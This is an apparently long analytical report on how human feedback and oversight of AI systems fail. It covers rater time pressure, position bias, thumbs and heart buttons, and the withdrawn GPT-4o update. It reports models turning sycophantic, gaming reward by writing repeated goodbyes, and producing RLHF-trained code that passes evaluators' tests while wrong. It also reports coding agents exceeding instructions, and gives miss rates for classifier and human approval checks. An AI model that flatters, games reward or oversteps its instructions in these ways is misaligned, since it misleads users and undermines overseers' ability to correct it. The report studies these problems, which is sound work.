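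News reports describe similar pressure on the people who rate Google's AI. According to The Guardian's *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart*, published in September 2025, one rater had to complete dozens of tasks a day at roughly ten minutes each. Another rater told The Guardian of pressure to work faster while handling medical topics such as chemotherapy for bladder cancer, according to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*. The contractor GlobalLogic paid its raters $16 to $21 an hour, so hourly pay evidently doesn't remove time pressure. GlobalLogic declined to comment for a report on its raters in The Nation (2025).

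Google told the Guardian that ratings help it measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, hurried ratings would distort its evaluations but not its training data. They could still affect what users receive if Google uses those evaluations to choose between versions of a model.

Some earlier raters had even less time. Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* cites a Bloomberg report that people assessing answers from Bard, Gemini's predecessor, sometimes had as little as three minutes. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers by the union Communications Workers of America, also lists time pressure among the ways these workers lack control over their work.

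Pay per item creates pressure to work fast even without a timer. The students in the story study each received $100 for all 60 pairs, so at their recorded speeds the fastest earned about $46 an hour and the slowest about $14. On commercial platforms, unpaid time adds to the pressure. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites a 2022 study in which workers in the Global South spent 22.7 hours a week on platforms, 7.8 of them unpaid. Working faster is one way to make up for those hours. But according to SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, crowdwork platforms pay only if the client approves the work, which gives workers a reason not to rush.

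These accounts are good evidence that time pressure exists. They don't compare hurried labels with unhurried ones, so they can't show how much the pressure reduces accuracy.

### Fatigue and strain

The students in the story study kept a steady pace, and four of the seven reported no fatigue. Of the three who did, one said fatigue would have changed their labels and two said "maybe". They could spread the work over seven days, so the result is weak evidence about someone rating answers for a full shift. A steady pace doesn't rule out fatigue either, since a tired annotator can keep clicking at the same speed while reading less carefully.

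Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that annotators under sustained strain from distressing material come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. This could happen when the prompts in a preference task involve abuse or suicide, or when annotators move to preference work after labelling violent content for safety training. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and they acknowledge that direct evidence from preference ranking "remains limited".

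If annotators share employers, schedules and material, their labels may shift together. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk estimate how much information this costs with a standard survey formula:

effective number of annotators = N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

N is the number of annotators, n is the number in each group with shared conditions, and ρ is the correlation between their labels within a group. With 1,000 annotators in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the labels are only as informative as those of 48 independent people. If each person gives one label, the margin of error on an even split grows from about 3 percentage points to 14, which would make a small bias harder to detect. The correlation of 0.1 is illustrative, because no one has measured it among annotators who compare chatbot answers.

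Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose checking whether annotators favor validating responses more as they see more distressing material. If this preference stays stable after accounting for topic, model version and changes to the instructions, their hypothesis becomes less likely. The check requires records of individual annotators' work, which companies rarely release. Even a clear trend wouldn't prove that strain was the cause, because annotators' tasks may change over the same period. A company could control for this by inserting the same ordinary comparisons at random points in different annotators' shifts. Differences between early and late answers would then measure the combined effect of fatigue and strain, and varying the amount of distressing material shown beforehand would help separate the two.

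## What votes collected in working products show

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers paid people to label items the researchers had chosen. Some products collect preferences from people using them for their own purposes, such as a programmer who accepts a suggested piece of code. These votes come from real tasks, but users decide whether to vote, and the people running the product rarely vary the interface on purpose.

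### Two completions, two keys

Copilot Arena is a free extension for Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor. When a programmer pauses, it shows two completions from different models, one above the other. Tab inserts the top one, Shift+Tab inserts the bottom one, and a programmer who wants neither keeps typing. Chi and colleagues counted each insertion as a vote for the model that wrote it. In three months they collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 unpaid users.

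Programmers took the top completion 86 per cent of the time, but it always had the easier key, Tab, which many programmers already use to accept code suggestions. The position term of 1.8 calculated earlier is therefore the sum of a preference for the top and a preference for Tab, and we can't tell from the votes how much each contributes. To separate them, the researchers would have had to swap the keys for a random half of users.

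The researchers checked whether programmers were reflexively pressing Tab to choose the top completion. The median time to choose was 6 seconds for the top completion and 9 for the bottom one, so they concluded that choosing the top one was not automatic. But 6 seconds is also long enough to read one completion, find it good enough and press Tab without looking at the other.

Another of their results fits this explanation. Programmers who chose the bottom completion took longer when the two completions were similar, as we would expect from people comparing them. Similarity made no such difference for those who chose the top one. Many votes for the top completion may therefore mean that it was acceptable, not that it was better.

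Because Chi and colleagues randomised the order of completions, position bias should shrink the gaps between models without changing their ranking. Even if programmers read only the top completion, the ranking would still reflect how often they accepted each model's completion when it came first. The best and worst models' fitted scores differed by 0.22, so the best would win about 55 per cent of votes between the two. If position bias shrank that gap by about half, as the earlier formula suggests, the best would win about 61 per cent without the bias.

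Longer completions won more often even after the researchers adjusted for which model wrote them. This preference may be reasonable, since a longer completion can save more typing. Adjusting for length and speed changed some rankings in the middle of the leaderboard but not its broad tiers.

**Delay.** Programmers were less likely to accept either completion when they had to wait longer. The extension showed both completions only when the slower one was ready, so a delay couldn't favour one model within a pair, but it did affect which pairs received votes. The researchers began choosing faster pairs of models more often, which cut the median wait from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds. They did not assign delays at random, so the lower acceptance after longer waits may partly come from differences between fast and slow models or between the tasks they were given.

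### A natural experiment on Stack Exchange

Everyone who used Copilot Arena saw the same layout, so its votes can't show how a different layout would have affected them. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow, changed its layout, so votes from before and after can be compared. Its pages list answers by score, the number of votes for an answer minus the votes against it. Answers with equal scores appeared from oldest to newest until August 2009, and in random order after that.

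*Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman, 2019) used this change to measure position bias. It looked at votes for one of exactly two tied answers, cast before the asker had accepted any answer. The Stack Overflow data included about 200,000 of these votes from before the change and 2.8 million from after.

The older of two tied answers was up to 30 per cent more likely, in relative terms, to win the vote when it always came first than when the order was random. The increase was largest on pages with many answers. On pages with 15 answers, the older answer got about 45 per cent of the pair's votes when it was always first and about 35 per cent when the order was random. Random order put it first half the time, so it must have got only about 25 per cent when it came second.

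These figures give a position term of about 0.45 in log-odds, a quarter of Copilot Arena's. If the two answers were equally good, the first would get about 61 per cent of the votes.

The site made the change for everyone at once, so this compares two periods rather than randomly assigned groups. Stack Overflow was growing quickly, and later voters may have behaved differently. Burghardt and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they used only the six months before and after the change, which makes that explanation less likely.

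An earlier study of the same change, by Oktay, Taylor and Jensen in 2010, found no statistically significant position bias. Burghardt and colleagues point out that it apparently combined the data from all questions. Most questions have few answers, and position matters less for those, so combining them with questions that have many answers could have hidden the effect. The 2010 study also had much less data from after the change.

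Burghardt and colleagues then ran an experiment on Mechanical Turk in which workers picked the best answers to questions about English. The answers appeared in random order. Some workers also saw scores beside them, which the researchers had made up and used to sort the list.

| Setting | Choices on screen | Position people favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot Arena | 2 completions | First, 86% |
| Stack Overflow, two tied answers | About 15 answers | First, about 61% if equally good |
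| Mechanical Turk, invented scores | 2 answers | First, 58% |
| Mechanical Turk, invented scores | 8 answers | Top half, 68% |
| Mechanical Turk, no scores | 8 answers | Those nearer the top |
| Mechanical Turk, no scores | 2 answers | Last |

The last row is the closest to an ordinary preference label, and it shows a bias in the opposite direction. The researchers don't know why. Developers therefore can't apply a position correction from one interface to another, or even assume that the first response has the advantage.

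When workers saw two answers with visible scores, their votes split between the positions in almost the same way as real votes on Stack Exchange's non-technical sites. Burghardt and colleagues find this striking because the real answers were sorted by votes and the experimental ones by invented scores. They infer that position often matters more than quality. But the workers and the sites' users had different motives and saw different questions, so the similar splits could have different causes.

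These causes are hard to separate using only the sites' records. A good answer collects votes, which move it up the page, and its position and visible score may then attract more votes. Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019), in *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, tried to separate the causes on three Stack Exchange sites using instrumental variables. To estimate the effect of position, this method needs a variable that affects where an answer appears but has no other influence on its votes.

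They found that ordinary regression underestimated position bias by a factor of up to 1.9 and overestimated the influence of earlier votes by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3. No one can test from the records whether such a variable has any other influence, so these corrections depend on the researchers' reasoning about how the sites work.

### The French government's arena

Chatbot arenas ask visitors to compare models directly. In *compar:IA*, Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) describe one that the French government opened in October 2024 to collect preferences in French. A visitor types any prompt, reads two anonymous answers side by side, and votes for one of the models or reacts to individual messages. The site then reveals the models' names. By February 2026 it had collected over 250,000 votes.

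The paper lists many possible biases in these votes:

- Visitors may prefer answers that are longer, more confident or more conversational, or that contain more emojis and formatting.
- The opening of an answer may count for too much.
- Visitors may favour answers that agree with them.
- A slow answer may put people off, even though the site shows both answers together.
- Some visitors may vote without reading both answers.
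- People who visit an arena are often already interested in AI, and may write short prompts to test the models instead of doing real work.

Termignon and colleagues did not measure how much any of these affects the votes, though for several they cite research on other datasets. They did measure the make-up of the data and found that about 89 per cent of it is in French, 32 per cent of prompts fall under science and technology or education, and fewer than 6 per cent of queries use a prompt the site suggested. The education figure supports their concern about who takes part, because schools and universities use the site heavily.

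The government publishes most of the data, so other researchers can test for some of these biases, for example by counting the words, emojis and lists in winning and losing answers. But they can't tell from the text whether a visitor read both answers, and the site doesn't collect ages, occupations or other personal details. It also doesn't require an account, so researchers can't track visitors over time to see whether a few enthusiasts cast many of the votes.

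Differences in how models are set up, which voters can't see, can also look like preferences. Proprietary models usually came with standing instructions on how to behave, while open models on the site at first had none. Termignon and colleagues say this may have put the open models at a disadvantage in some cases. The site has since made its policy more consistent, but the older votes remain in the data.

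### What a feedback button records

In a comparison, one person judges two answers to the same prompt. With a thumbs-up button, users decide whether and when to rate an answer. This difference affects what a model can learn from each kind of feedback.

Suppose the chance of a click depends on a, how readily this user clicks in this kind of conversation, and q, the quality of the answer:

P(click) = σ(a + q)

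A person's general readiness to click affects votes on single answers, but it cancels out when the same person compares two answers in the same conversation. Someone chatting with a favourite character may click the vote button for almost any answer, while someone fixing a spreadsheet may never click it. A reward model trained to predict clicks can therefore be accurate by recognising the kind of conversation, and learn little about which answers are good.

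Clicks are also rare. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied the "Love" reaction in Meta's chatbot, a heart users can add by pressing and holding a message. About one message in a thousand received one. The hearts were concentrated in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and users often gave them at the end of a conversation.

To train a reward model on the hearts, the researchers labeled every message without a heart as 0. If a user never used the button, the answers they liked therefore got the same label as the answers they hated. The reward model also gave low scores to some proper refusals, since people rarely send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request.

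A thumbs-down button gives a company more information about failures, but the company still has no rating if a user leaves after a bad answer without clicking anything. A user who doesn't notice a mistake may also give the answer a thumbs-up.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. In its own account, OpenAI is more cautious about blaming the thumbs ratings for the model's flattery than people often are.

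In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Its fuller account a few days later listed several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal from thumbs ratings. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and "likely" amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

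By the company's account, the thumbs signal was probably one contributor to the harm, partly because of what it displaced. The company calls this an early assessment. It does not report training the same update without the signal, which would have shown how much difference the signal made.

According to the same account, some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it. If users click to reward flattery, a model that has learned to flatter will tend to pass a test that counts clicks. OpenAI had no separate test for sycophancy at that stage.

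### Later evidence from Meta and Anthropic

Han and colleagues ran the comparison that the GPT-4o case lacked. They trained three versions of a model that differed only in how heavily the reward weighted predicted hearts, then randomly assigned users of Meta's chatbot to one of the three. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
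|---|---|---|---|
| None | — | — | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28 per cent increase amounts to only 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The models also scored lower on helpfulness with a separate reward model and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users whose messages were unclear.

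The model's goodbyes came from how people used the heart button. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, probably because users were thanking the chatbot for the whole conversation. The reward model credited the last message, so the language model learned to write more goodbyes. This is unusually direct evidence that how people use a feedback button can affect how the trained model behaves. It doesn't show how a different button would have performed, because every user had the same one.

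*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports similar problems with votes on the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users tended to leave clarifying questions unrated and give a thumbs-up to the final, concrete answer, so a model trained to predict those clicks scored wordy answers above useful questions. Thumbs-up also clustered around flattery at the end of conversations. The ratio of positive to negative labels varied greatly between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the model could easily predict clicks from the type of use rather than the quality of the response.

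Nie and colleagues describe these patterns but give no figures for most of them. They concluded that models of user clicks were unsuitable as a direct reward, and used them only as one of several scores for choosing among sampled responses. They reached this conclusion partly because people engaged less with the project's twelfth version, even though a reward model trained on user traffic had given it a win rate above 70 per cent.

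In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied more serious effects in conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed their moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But among conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm had a higher thumbs-up rate than the baseline.

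This doesn't prove that people were rewarding the harmful part. These conversations were more common in personal subjects such as relationships, where users may give positive votes more readily whatever the answer. The researchers also measured only the potential for harm, since they usually couldn't see what users went on to believe or do.

Replacing the button with comparisons might not solve the problem either. On invented prompts, Sharma and colleagues found that a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes gave the more disempowering answer a higher score. Both methods usually record what people like at the time, but a user may not regret an AI-written message until after sending it.

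### People who never vote

Votes from working products have advantages that are hard to reproduce in an experiment. In Copilot Arena, programmers voted while working on their own files, and the resulting model rankings had almost no correlation with most standard coding tests (0.1 or less), compared with 0.62 for votes on coding questions in Chatbot Arena. Products also let researchers test retrained models with users, as Han and colleagues did.

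But the votes come from a small and unusual part of how people use these products. Copilot Arena served over 4.5 million suggestions and collected 11,604 votes. Many suggestions probably appeared while a programmer was still typing, and others may have been poor, so votes are missing for different reasons. On compar:IA, users know that the government may publish their prompts, and many avoid confidential work, so the votes provide little evidence of how the models handle it.

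Self-selection can even reverse a result. Suppose 10,000 users see an agreeable answer and another 10,000 see one that corrects them.

| | Agreeable answer | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Users satisfied | 6,000 | 7,000 |
| Satisfied users who click thumbs-up | 2% (120) | 1% (70) |
| Dissatisfied users who click thumbs-down | 0.5% (20) | 2% (60) |
| Thumbs-up as a share of clicks | 86% | 54% |

More people are satisfied with the correction, but the agreeable answer looks much better because it gets more grateful clicks and fewer angry ones. Randomly assigning users to the two answers doesn't help, since the answers change who clicks. The company could detect the problem only by learning what the silent users thought, for example by surveying a random sample of them and getting most to reply.

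## Studies of people checking AI work with AI help

Product users mostly vote on whether they like an answer, but developers also need to know whether it is right, and reviewers may lack the time or knowledge to tell. In a 2024 OpenAI experiment, contractors with a median of five years' Python experience spent about 50 minutes on each program and still missed many of its bugs.

A model can do some of this checking and show reviewers a critique (a list of faults), a verdict, the evidence it found or its level of confidence. Each could affect the reviewers' feedback differently. A critique draws attention to faults and away from strengths. A verdict is a suggested label, and a confidence figure may affect how carefully the reviewer checks. Evidence leaves the decision to the reviewer, but the model chooses what to quote.

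### Rising approval without better answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied reviewers who had no AI help. The researchers used RLHF to train one small model to answer questions about long passages and defend its answers, and another to write programs. The reviewers then judged outputs from before and after this training, without knowing which were which.

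| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

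The outputs were hardly more correct after training. Each question had two possible answers, so an error rate of 58.5 per cent is worse than guessing.

The 35 people who judged answers had three minutes for each one and used all of it. They could consult the passage, but reading it in full would have taken about 15 minutes. The ten students who judged programs had ten minutes for each one and could write tests and run the code. They spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540), so their extra mistakes on those programs didn't come from less effort. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limits or the tools, so we can't tell how many errors more time or better tools would have prevented.

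The programming result shows how training can make a reviewer's tests less reliable. In a pilot study, evaluators typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. After training, some of the model's incorrect programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. Its code was also harder to read, so evaluators relied even more on their tests.

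A later check of the researchers' code casts doubt on the question-answering results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the reward model never received the passage. The language model received so little of it that 86 to 88 per cent of examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. Training therefore had little chance of making the answers more accurate, but could still make them more persuasive.

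Chandna and colleagues reran the version based on Chatbot Arena votes with full passages and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, it learned little, though its reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. The missing text was therefore a major problem, but it may not fully explain the original result.

They didn't repeat the human evaluation or rerun the programming experiment, in which about a third of the problem descriptions were also cut short. The original judgements are still good evidence that people with these limits and tools approve many wrong outputs, but much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading.

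*Machine Bullshit* (2025) is consistent with the original result. It found that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect evaluator rating by 48 per cent, to more than 80 per cent. In a simulated marketplace, RLHF also increased all four kinds of misleading language the study measured, including unverified claims and true but deceptive statements.

### Critiques of summaries and code

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI ran the first large test of giving reviewers model-written critiques, in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They asked people to list the faults in summaries of long passages, with no time limit. Some worked alone, while others also saw up to eight critiques, sorted by the model's predicted helpfulness score for each. Reviewers could click a "use" button to copy a critique into their own list and edit it there.

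Some of the summaries contained a fault that their writers had planted to mislead readers. Reviewers with critiques found the fault 45 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for those without. Reviewers edited only 15 per cent of the critiques they used, which could mean that the critiques were good or that the reviewers accepted them too easily.

The writers of the misleading summaries judged whether each criticism was valid. They accepted 71 per cent of criticisms from reviewers with help and 73 per cent from reviewers without it. Reviewers with help also listed more criticisms, so a developer counting faults would get more real ones and more false ones. The published averages imply that, with help, valid criticisms rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary and invalid ones from about 0.23 to 0.39.

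Critiques also lowered the average score for ordinary model-written summaries from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. The lower scores may be more accurate, since reviewers working alone had missed real faults. But some of the drop could come from showing reviewers only faults, since a list of faults is unlikely to raise a score.

If a model's criticism lowered a reviewer's ratings of both answers equally, it wouldn't change which one the reviewer preferred. But if the model finds more to criticise in long answers, the reviewer may start to prefer short ones. Saunders and colleagues first tried a comparison task but found it harder to work with, so they didn't measure the effect on preference labels.

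In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to criticise code and tested it with contractors who also worked on ChatGPT's training data. Contractors inserted bugs into model-written programs and described each one. CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than other contractors did when they reviewed the programs without AI help.

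The researchers then gave contractors a form pre-filled with CriticGPT's critique. The contractors often kept its comments unchanged or deleted them, but added their own less often.

| Reviewer | Coverage of serious problems | Invented bugs and trivial complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor alone | Lowest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | About the same as the team | Most |
| Contractor with CriticGPT | Higher than the contractor alone | Between the two |

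The contractors therefore contributed mainly by removing bad comments. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that people with CriticGPT outperformed people without it 60 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference.

McAleese and colleagues also used CriticGPT to look for problems in answers from ChatGPT training data that one contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24 per cent of these cases, the second contractor said the critique had found a fault that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly poor ratings to 6 per cent of "flawless" answers.

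The gap may exist because CriticGPT picked out the worst answers, or because its critiques changed how reviewers judged them. Telling these apart would require some reviewers to judge the same flagged answers without seeing the critiques. If CriticGPT does pick out the worst answers, developers could use it to decide what to check again, even if they never showed its comments to anyone.

The length of a critique is also a design choice. By changing one setting, the researchers could make CriticGPT list more problems, so that it caught more bugs but also raised more false alarms. They don't know which balance is best for RLHF, because finding out would require collecting labels and training a model at each setting. They also didn't test whether labels made with CriticGPT lead to a better model. They warn that critics could introduce consistent biases. For instance, a critic might often flag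 correct but unusual code.

**Shared critiques.** Models now write much better critiques than these. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging review comments on 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. AI comments were more often correct, important and well supported than those of the top-rated human reviewer. But different AI reviewers made the same points far more often than different human reviewers did.

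Human reviewers who start from the same critique may also reach more similar judgements. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a trial in which four people read the same AI critique of a paper and scored the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. One paper and four people are too few to establish an effect, but we would expect a narrower range if a critique determines which issues people consider.

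### Evidence, verdicts and confidence

A reviewer needs to rely on an AI when it is right and disregard it when it is wrong. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warned that raters given a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), also from DeepMind, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested which displays cause this deference.

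Raters in the study checked whether sentences from Gemini's answers were factually accurate. An AI checker searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers estimated the checker's confidence by running it 50 times and measuring the share of valid results that gave the most common verdict.

Across 1,918 sentences, the AI was right on 87.7 per cent and the majority verdict of unassisted people was right on 80.6 per cent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 per cent or lower, people were right on 71.3 per cent and the AI on 60.5 per cent. Using people's verdicts for these sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent.

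The researchers then tested nine displays of the AI's work and compared each with giving people no help. About 72 people used each display. The table gives the main results for the low-confidence sentences, where people's judgement mattered most.

| What raters saw | Effect when the AI was right | Effect when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | None detected | None detected |
| Search results and quoted evidence | More accurate (79.3% against 71.3%) | None detected (64.0% against 61.5%) |
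| Verdict alone | More accurate | None detected |
| Verdict and confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | More accurate (86%) | Less accurate |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | More accurate (84%) | Less accurate |
| Two opposing cases, one for each verdict | None detected | None detected |

When the AI's verdict was wrong, raters who saw it with either the AI's confidence or its evidence and reasoning were less accurate than without help, which is a sign of overreliance. Correctly telling them that the AI's confidence was low did not prevent this. Raters who saw only a wrong verdict also did slightly worse than without help, but the difference could be due to chance.

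Quoted evidence was the only display that significantly improved accuracy overall. But as with suggested labels, the effect of following the AI depends on how often it is right, and it was wrong on about 40 per cent of these sentences. A developer who sends only hard cases to people should therefore test the display on such cases.

Jain and colleagues report that combining the AI's verdicts with human verdicts gave 91.3 per cent accuracy when people saw evidence and 89.3 per cent when they did not. But the two sets of human verdicts came from different stages of the project, and some of the later raters had already practised. In another round, combined accuracy was 90.3 per cent with practised raters who had no help, so practice could explain part of the two-point gain.

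By that later round, unassisted raters' individual accuracy had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent across all the sentences. Evidence no longer helped raters on the hard sentences, and the full display with verdict and confidence reduced their odds of being right by about 27 per cent. A display that helps new raters may therefore make the same raters less accurate a few weeks or months later. A developer would need to keep collecting some labels without the display to notice this change.

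### Approval prompts in coding agents

Before a coding agent changes a file or runs a command, it may ask the user to approve, but these requests are often hard to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveyed approval designs and found that most prompts in working products show a raw command on one line. Some ask only whether to allow the action.

Even a short command can give the user little information about what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of *python3 setup.py*, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. The study examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files. Problems with users' review of the agent's actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31 the approval prompt hadn't given them enough information.

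Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users about every file change and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In August 2026, the company made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, a classifier model decides whether most actions may go ahead and blocks those it judges risky. Its verdict is therefore the default oversight signal for those actions, and the user steps in mainly after repeated blocks or when Claude asks for help.

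Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93 per cent of prompts, and the company's later announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97 per cent. Anthropic thinks such a high rate suggests that many users approve reflexively.

The approval rate alone can't show whether users review commands carefully, because most commands are probably harmless. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 commands are dangerous. A careful user who refuses exactly those 10 approves 99 per cent. A careless user who refuses 30 at random approves 97 per cent and probably catches none of the dangerous ones. To tell these users apart, we need to know which commands they refuse.

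Anthropic also points out that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude proposes, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. Users may read plans more carefully, but they can also reject a plan because they want a different approach, so the comparison doesn't prove that they pay no attention to individual requests.

Users who approve fewer individual steps may still be paying attention. Another Anthropic study, summarised in Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, found that experienced users let the agent run without approvals more often but also interrupted it more. Blockchain News reports that the share of sessions without approvals rose from about 20 to over 40 per cent, and the share of turns with an interruption rose from about 5 to 9 per cent. Users who watch the agent's work and step in may oversee it better than users who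 approve every line.

### Planting a dangerous command

Anthropic has more direct evidence that people miss dangerous requests. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for. They refused 13.6 per cent of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89 per cent of them.

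Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue or habit could explain the drop, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized where the dangerous commands appeared, and testers who reached 50 prompts may have clicked through faster from the start. They also worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so real users might be more careful.

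Human review adds most where people's mistakes differ from the model's. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so adding their refusals to auto mode's would barely have helped. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's. In DeepMind's fact-checking experiment, by contrast, people did better than the AI on the cases it found hard.

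The test compares auto mode with hurried or inattentive reviewers, not careful ones. In an earlier evaluation, Anthropic found that the classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, and blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary ones. The company acknowledged that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully. It also had an interest in defending the product decision that its later tests support, though it published the counts, so readers can check the arithmetic.

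### Changing what the prompt shows

Better information can lead people to refuse more of an agent's dangerous requests. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the full invoices into a file, then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so the user can recognise the problem only by knowing what the agent did earlier.

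The researchers tested four screens on 80 volunteers, with 20 people per screen. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The action, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
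| The same facts, with their combined effect spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last screen described what the file contained and where it would go, but people had to decide for themselves whether that broke the rules. People made the fewest unsafe approvals with this screen. After adjustment, their rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower than with the full log, but the difference could be due to chance (95 per cent interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher). Most of the improvement came from giving people more information.

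If 10 of 1,000 requests were unsafe, replacing the short description with the last screen would prevent about three unsafe approvals. At the rates in the table, it would also lead to about 58 more refusals of harmless requests, and reading the prompts would take nearly five hours longer. People might also be less suspicious than they were in the experiment, where half the requests were unsafe.

A screen that makes checking easier can also create false confidence. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports a test of a new display of an agent's steps with 12 people. The display helped them find errors faster, but when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

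People who see fewer approval prompts don't necessarily review each one more carefully. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, another relied on an automated reviewer, and a third set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

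Rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but people using them blocked only about 40 per cent of the excessive actions, while people who approved each action blocked about 60 per cent. The people using rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. Perhaps setting rules made them feel that the agent was already under control. Yan can't isolate the cause, because the three designs differed in several ways.

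### How much an approval reveals

Developers could use approvals as training data, assuming that an approved action is a good one. The figures from Claude Code suggest that approvals might be a weak signal. Suppose 1 per cent of commands are dangerous, and users approve 97 per cent of harmless commands and 86.4 per cent of dangerous ones, the rate among Anthropic's testers. About 0.9 per cent of the approved commands would be dangerous, almost the same share as before review. With the approval rates from Hossain and colleagues' last screen, the share would fall to about 0.3 per cent.

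Refusals would also be hard to interpret, because only about 4 per cent of refused commands would be dangerous, based on the Claude Code figures. A model trained to avoid whatever users refuse would mostly learn to avoid commands that users refused because of inconvenience, taste or misunderstanding.

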